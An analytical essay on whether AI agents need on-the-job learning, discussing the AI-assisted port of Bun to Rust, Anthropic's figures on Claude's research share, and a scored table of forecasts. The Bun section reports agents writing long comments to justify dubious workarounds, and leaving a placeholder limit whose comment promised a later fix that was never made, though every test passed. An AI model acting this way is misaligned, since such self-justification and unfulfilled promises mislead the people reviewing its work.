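Agents have completed one very large job without any lasting update to their weights. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to convert Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he is not an independent source. But the result is in use. Sumner says Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June,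 and Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which is consistent with Sumner's statement.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how common patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a porting guide. Other copies of Claude worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a table. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, Sumner set up loops in which one copy converted a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another fixed them. The reviewers saw only the code changes, not the first copy's reasoning. At the peak, 64 copies were running at once. Later loops fixed compiler errors and then the failing tests.

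A fresh copy could take over any part of this work, because everything it needed was in the old code, the guide, the table or the test results. Willison stresses that Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could check the new version. On one Linux system they make nearly 1.4 million separate checks.

The process improved during those 11 days, largely because Sumner spent most of the period reading the output and correcting how the agents worked. Copies of Claude working in the same folder were undoing one another's changes, so he had the instructions changed to forbid the commands that caused this. When copies began to write long comments defending dubious workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within hours. A good human team might have worked out both rules by itself, but here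 Sumner worked them out and the agents received them as text.

At list prices the port cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of the original. It introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since fixed. In one, the agents wrote a temporary size limit, with a comment that the real value would be added in a later phase, but they never added it. This lowered Bun's limit on the number of filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272. Every test had passed, but some real projects exceeded the new limit.

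The port is a strong counterexample to the idea that a year's worth of skilled work needs workers who learn as they go. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary office work, where nobody has a complete working example of the right output.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Research is harder to specify in advance. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the term comes from a scale developed by Epoch AI. At the third level, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At the fourth, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the fifth, it identifies a problem, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use with no person involved.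 The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any of the work measured.

That zero counts less against autonomous agents than it seems to, because the fifth level requires more independence than most jobs do. Few laboratories would let a junior researcher choose a problem and deploy the solution without asking anyone. An agent at the fourth level is closer to an ordinary employee with a manager, but how close depends on how much the manager supervises, which the percentage doesn't measure.

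Anthropic also derived the figure itself, from internal records such as Slack messages, and says it used its own models to do the rating. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that capability benchmarks, the usual alternative, may not reflect real automation either. They propose measures such as the share of research spending that goes on capital, which would be harder to bias than a survey answer.

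METR later examined Anthropic from inside, between August and October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that using AI in research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In informal polls, some staff had said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarizing METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered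 most useful.

Claude's share of the work grew quickly while its weights stayed frozen in use, so most of the growth presumably came from new models and better harnesses. It is harder to say what keeps people involved in the rest. Missing experience is one candidate. Another is review: The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more. The company compared this to Amdahl's law, a formula for the effect of speeding up only one part of a job:

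overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that the part took and s is how many times faster it has become. If writing code took half of a project's time and now goes ten times as fast, the project as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. An agent that learned on the job would help with this only if its code came to need less checking.

### Interventions, adoption and profits

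OpenAI's agents also needed a good deal of help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Agents therefore finished less than half of those successful tasks alone, and the share is lower still once failed tasks are counted. If agents succeeded at 80 percent of all such tasks, for example, they finished less than 40 percent alone.

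People may intervene to supply a fact about the company's systems, stop a bad plan, approve a risky command, or change what they asked for. An agent that learned from experience would need to be told fewer facts and might make fewer bad plans. OpenAI could find out how much this would help by counting the interventions in which someone repeated what an agent had already been told on an earlier task. If a third were repeats, the agents would be losing a lot by forgetting, but if hardly any were, they would mainly need better judgement.

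Business statistics bear less directly on the premise. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms that saw any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37 percent. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

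Patel would read such figures as evidence that the models lack something. In his first essay on the subject, he denied that stodgy management kept large companies from transforming their work with AI, and by December 2025 he was calling the slow-diffusion explanation a "cope". He quoted the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who had argued that highly skilled immigrants fit into a new country's economy immediately and that AGI could do the same. Patel added that a humanlike AI should be even easier to hire than a person, because it could read a company's files in minutes and the company would be copying an agent that had already proved itself.

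This is a good argument that today's agents don't match people, but the gap need not be in learning. An agent that clicks the wrong button once an hour would spread just as slowly. Some obstacles are also unrelated to ability. An immigrant accountant can sign for her work and lose her license over it, which may matter more to a firm's insurer than her ability to learn on the job. Profits may also stay flat because a company passes its savings on to customers or spends them on the AI itself.

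Isolating the effect of learning would require comparing jobs that are equally easy to check but differ in how much of the local knowledge is written down. Software, where agents have spread fastest, can't provide this comparison because programmers have both written code and automatic tests. Anthropic's Economic Index of January 2026 gives Mowshowitz some support. People using the chat product worked together with Claude in just over half of conversations, while automated use dominated the traffic from customers' own programs. Firms that write software around a model seem to delegate more to it, although one automated request may be a very small step in a process.

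### New models in place of experience

A firm whose agent doesn't improve can replace it with a better one every few months. R&D World reports Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1, which scored 52.6 percent on a test of scientific research tasks, up from 24.7 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5. The upgrade closed 37 percent of the gap between the old score and a perfect one. In *Continual Learning Bench*, the system that gained most from its own experience closed 25.4 percent of the corresponding gap. The two tests have little in common, and one result comes from the developer, but an employer choosing between an upgrade and an agent that remembers might sensibly take the upgrade.

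However, the two improve different things. Suppose that in every thousand invoices the agent makes 48 mistakes from general weaknesses, such as misreading a scan, and 30 because it doesn't know something about the firm. Suppose also that each new model halves the general mistakes but doesn't reduce the firm-specific ones.

| New models since the start | General mistakes | Local mistakes | Total | Local share |
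|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 30 | 78 | 38% |
| 1 | 24 | 30 | 54 | 56% |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | 42 | 71% |
| 3 | 6 | 30 | 36 | 83% |

As the agent gets much better, missing local knowledge goes from a minor cause of its mistakes to the main one. Greenblatt may therefore have been right in 2025 that something else held agents back, and Patel may be right about agents a few years later.

The assumption that local mistakes stay at 30 is too harsh. An agent running on a stronger model will notice more in the ledger, ask better questions and make better use of its notes, so a new release can lower that number even if it contains no information about the firm. But a release can't supply facts that nobody recorded, such as that Harlow's drivers switched to electronic slips in July, or that the manager wants disputed bills held back until she has telephoned the supplier. A new model may even break something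 that worked, for example by over-applying an instruction that somebody wrote to correct the previous model's bad habit.

Upgrades can substitute for learning on the job only while they keep coming. Bricken's argument supposes that AI progress has stalled, in which case a firm would have to rely on collected data, its own notes and a redesigned office. A deliberate slowdown, which Amodei called for in September, would also make upgrades a weaker substitute.

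### Unwritten preferences

Sumner could leave most of the Bun port to copies of Claude that had never seen the project because the old program defined correct behavior and the tests caught most deviations. Much routine bookkeeping could be almost as well specified and checked. If the firm writes down its rules for each supplier and matches every entry to a delivery and a payment, a newly started agent can do most of the work without learning on the job.

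The monthly letter to the firm's investors, by contrast, requires knowledge that isn't in the files. An agent can copy the length and tone of old letters, but the chairman can't bear any mention of a failed warehouse project, and this isn't written down anywhere. Someone has to tell the agent, which can then keep a note so that it needn't be told again. The premise is therefore true of this letter only if "learning" includes keeping notes, and not just changing the model's weights. Firms already have products that can keep such notes.

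The premise is hardest to avoid in jobs where one employer's preferences are numerous, keep changing and become apparent only when someone is annoyed. Few other people do the same job, so collecting data for it isn't worth paying for, and nobody may point out a mistake for months. Patel's editors work under these conditions, as do executive assistants and lawyers several years into a case. Even a far more capable model would start such a job unfamiliar with the employer. Firms do pay for capable outsiders, such as interim managers and consultants, often at higher daily rates than their own staff earn. But someone who knows the firm usually briefs these outsiders when they arrive and is still there after they leave.

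## What did each side predict, and how have the predictions fared?

Most of the people in this dispute have also said when they expect agents to learn on the job. Their dates run from 2026 to about 2035, and most have not yet passed. The table adds Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. The verdicts are based on evidence published by late 2026.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
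|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Bricken, May 2025 | Agents can edit in Photoshop and book flights | May 2026 | Probably failed for flights |
| Douglas and Bricken, May 2025 | Agents can reliably do a person's taxes, if someone trains them to | End of 2026 | Too vague |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that AI can do his firm's taxes | 2028 | Open |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that AI learns office work as a person does | 2032 | Open |
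| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Even odds of the same | End of 2028 | Open |
| Amodei, July 2025 | The problem is easier than it seems | None | Too vague |
| Lambert, August 2025 | Memory and context will start to seem "magical" | February 2027 | Too vague |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade to fix this and other faults | About 2035 | Open |
| Patel, December 2025 | AI companies release something they call continual learning | End of 2026 | Arguably met |
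| Patel, December 2025 | Human level takes 5 to 10 years more | 2030 to 2036 | Open |
| Douglas, December 2025 | Probably solved "in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 | Failed in the stricter senses |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A "good chance" of solving it | February 2028 | Open |
| Mowshowitz, February 2026 | Skills and context will clearly be good enough | End of 2026 | Failed on "clearly" |

### Taxes by 2028

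Patel's tax test is fairly precise. The AI has to do his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week. That includes finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices, filling in the form and sending it to the tax authorities. Patel was betting against Douglas and Bricken, who by his account expected agents to do this by the end of 2026.

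On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Douglas said that by May 2026 an agent could "totally" apply three edits in a row in Photoshop, and he agreed that flight booking would be solved. He did not think an agent would do Patel's taxes "with a high degree of trust" by then. For the end of 2026, he was sure only that an agent could handle receipts for company expense reports. He thought a full tax return would depend on whether someone at an AI company cared enough to train a model for it, which might take one person a month.

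That condition makes the tax forecast almost impossible to prove wrong, since Douglas could always answer that nobody had tried. The flight-booking forecast had no such condition. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that models had gone from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs. That is fast progress, but an agent that succeeds at 70 percent of tasks would complete ten in a row only 3 percent of the time, if the tasks were independent and the agent never went back to fix a mistake. At 97 percent, it would complete all ten about 74 percent of the time. In June, Patel was still trying to explain why models had improved so slowly at using websites. OSWorld doesn't test flight booking specifically, but "solved" was probably too strong a word for how well models could book flights.

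Patel expected impressive demonstrations of computer use in 2026 and 2027, but no agent that could handle an involved week-long project from start to finish. The port of Bun took longer than a week, but it was programming work, and Sumner corrected the process throughout.

### Two dates for the same video editor

Patel's bet for 2032 was an AI that learns "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human, for any white collar work". His example was a video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences, his channel and his audience as deeply as a person would. "Any white collar work" is a much stricter standard than the example, since the prediction could fail if AI didn't learn as well as a human in just one profession.

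In February 2026, Patel put nearly the same test to Amodei, asking in what year Patel would have no preference between a human editor and an AI editor who had each worked for him for six months. Amodei guessed one to two years, perhaps three, and called this a fifty-fifty hunch. He was at least 95 percent confident of it happening within ten years. So the two men gave even odds to almost the same event, Amodei for February 2029 at the latest and Patel for 2032. This is the clearest disagreement between the two sides. The test applies whether the AI editor learns through its weights, its notes or a long context window.

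Amodei's early dates are very unlikely because the test takes six months. An AI editor that passed in February 2027 would have had to start work in August 2026. Patel wrote that month, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, that AIs can't do whole jobs as competently as people if all they can do is write text files from one session to the next. To pass by the latest date, the editor would have to start by August 2028. The test's main weakness is that Patel is the only judge, and he has argued one side of the question for over a year.

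Even-odds forecasts also reveal little by themselves. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, a penalty of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. With p = 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 either way, so Patel can't do well or badly on his two bets. They become informative only beside somebody else's.

Kokotajlo's reply to Patel allows such a comparison. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that collects forecasts, quotes his reasoning. He expected AI to become superhuman at coding first and then to speed up research, so that advances which feel as if they belong in 2032 would arrive in 2028. Suppose Patel would have given 25 percent for the end of 2028, where Kokotajlo gave 50. If agents still don't learn like people by then, an observer who had trusted the two equally should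 put

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 60 percent

on Patel's view. That is a small shift after three and a half years of waiting.

The ten-year forecast Karpathy gave Patel will take even longer to judge. It covers every fault he saw in agents, so he would still be right if continual learning arrived in 2027 but another fault lasted until 2035. Transformer also quotes him as saying that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning, but that estimate has no date.

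Patel and Amodei also disagree about revenue, and that disagreement may be settled sooner. Amodei thinks existing methods can generate trillions of dollars in revenue without further advances in continual learning. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel predicted that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and their models would be starting to earn hundreds of billions of dollars. He expected them to need something more to reach trillions. If revenue passes a trillion dollars a year while agents still keep what they learn in text files, Patel will have overestimated how much revenue depends on continual learning.

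### "Solved in a satisfying way"

Douglas's prediction is the boldest of those now due. *Perspectives on continual learning* quotes him as saying that continual learning would "probably" get solved in a satisfying way the next year. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), a weak source, places the remark on the podcast No Priors. The podcast released its episode *The 2026 AI Forecast* (2025) on 19 December 2025, and the episode description lists Douglas among the guests. Both gu-log and Transformer left out "probably".

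Amodei's best-known remark has also been quoted without its hedge. In The Singju Post's (2025) transcript of a podcast released on 30 July 2025, he said there was "maybe some evidence" that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer omits "maybe" and dates the remark to August. He argued that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier and had turned out to need only reinforcement learning. He expected scale to solve continual learning in the same way, with "a slightly different way of thinking about things". A claim about how hard a problem seems can't be scored, but the larger models in *Continual Learning Bench* gained no more from experience than the smaller ones, which is mild evidence against his prediction about scale.

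The published evidence is against Douglas on either of two meanings he may have had in mind for continual learning. He may have meant that an agent's weights keep changing as it works, without damage to its earlier abilities. Cursor's updates don't adapt a model to one workplace, and researchers have mostly tried methods that could do so on small models and in short tests. He may instead have meant learning as a human colleague does, but no published test has shown an agent doing this over months in a job.

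Agents do learn on the job if notes and saved context count as learning, and the dispute is then over whether that learning is "satisfying". The best system in *Continual Learning Bench* achieved only about a quarter of its possible improvement. Few employers would call the problem solved, though this much learning might be enough for a job like filing Harlow's invoices.

Mowshowitz predicted success in this broad sense in February 2026, writing that skills and context would solve continual learning, that this would be "plenty good enough", and that it would be clear within the year. But Patel still rejected the idea in August, and *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a 2026 research post, states that continual learning "largely doesn't exist yet in LLMs".

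Companies may have better unpublished methods. One researcher surveyed in *Perspectives on continual learning* thought the field might be closer to continual learning than outsiders imagine, because agents inside AI companies may already share a lot through code and skill files. According to gu-log, Google DeepMind researchers expected continual learning to be "fully realized" in 2026, but the only method gu-log mentions is Nested Learning. An investor asked Behrouz, who led that work, how far it went towards continual learning. Behrouz replied that it might be enough, "but I doubt that".

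### The early version, and who has changed their mind

Patel expected a broken early version of continual learning long before one that worked like a person's. In December 2025 he added that AI companies would probably release something within a year "which they call continual learning", and that it would be real progress. Cursor's frequent updates fit the substance of this prediction fairly well, but Patel was thinking of the large AI companies and of something sold under that name. In August 2026 he didn't point to any such release and still wrote about continual learning as something to come.

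His opinion of the models has risen. In June 2025 he rated them 5 out of 10 on his podcast tasks, and by February 2026 he was giving them perhaps 7 out of 10 for picking clips. He still complained that he had no way to help a model improve from 7 to 8. The August essay repeats the saxophone analogy almost unchanged.

Patel has changed his mind about how continual learning would affect competition. In December 2025, he expected rivals to copy the first company to make progress, which would prevent runaway gains for the leader. In August he predicted that continual learning would increase the leader's advantage, because the best model would attract the most demanding work and learn the most from it. Customers would also find it harder to switch. A programmer can now start a project with Codex and finish it with Claude Code, but replacing a model that had spent months learning how a firm works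 would be like firing an experienced employee. The two positions are compatible if rivals can copy a method but not the experience gathered with it, though Patel doesn't make that argument. These predictions can't be tested until a model capable of continual learning exists.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, changed his view further. In February 2026 he wrote that two new coding models, Codex 5.3 and Opus 4.6, had convinced him that in-context learning could do more about the problem than he had realized. When he gave Opus 4.6 a complex project, it looked through his earlier ones. It might notice, for example, that a dataset had caused trouble two months before because of an easily missed preparation step, and then plan around it. Ball struggled to see why this wasn't learning on the job. His experience is a good example of what a stronger model can do with old records, but it comes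 from programming, where the records are unusually complete.

### Rewriting Douglas's prediction

In 2023, Amodei told Patel that in three years it would be hard to tell an AI system from a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In February 2026, Patel said that Amodei had been right but that he himself felt unsatisfied, because he had assumed such a system could automate large parts of office work.

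Small changes in wording can also change forecasts a lot. *Perspectives on continual learning* asked AI safety researchers how likely it was that agents capable of continual learning would be widespread within three years. Five of the seven who answered gave less than 50 percent. One who said 40 percent would have said about 65 if the question had been about working prototypes instead of widespread use. Another thought the definition was too loose to forecast anything. The survey was tiny, and its organizers call it low-effort, but the difference of roughly 25 points is between one person's own estimates, so it doesn't depend on the sample.

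Even a prediction about a concrete event can be hard to judge. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits the writer's own January prediction that AIs would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she had decided that the prediction was clearly wrong, but when she checked, the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

Douglas's prediction could be rewritten like this:

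> By 31 December 2027, an agent on general sale will have worked for six months in the accounts departments of at least ten firms. An independent evaluator will give the same new invoices to the agent and to a copy without that experience. The original agent will make at least 30 percent fewer mistakes than the copy, and will score within one percentage point of the copy on a general bookkeeping test. The probability of this outcome is 60 percent.

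The general test checks that the agent hasn't lost earlier abilities. The 30 percent stands in for "satisfying" and the 60 percent for "probably", and Douglas might prefer other numbers. At 60 percent, his Brier penalty would be 0.16 if the prediction came true and 0.36 if it didn't.

As written, the prediction covers continual learning in the broad sense, since the agent may use its notes. To test whether the weights have learned, the evaluator would first delete the notes and saved sessions. An agent with frozen weights would then be identical to the fresh copy and would fail. To test for humanlike learning, the evaluator would use only invoices from suppliers new to both the agent and the firm's clerks, and would require the agent to cut its mistakes by as large a share as clerks hired on the same day. Someone could give these three versions probabilities of 60, 15 and 5 percent without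 contradiction. Patel and Douglas might agree on all three numbers but disagree about which version counts as continual learning.
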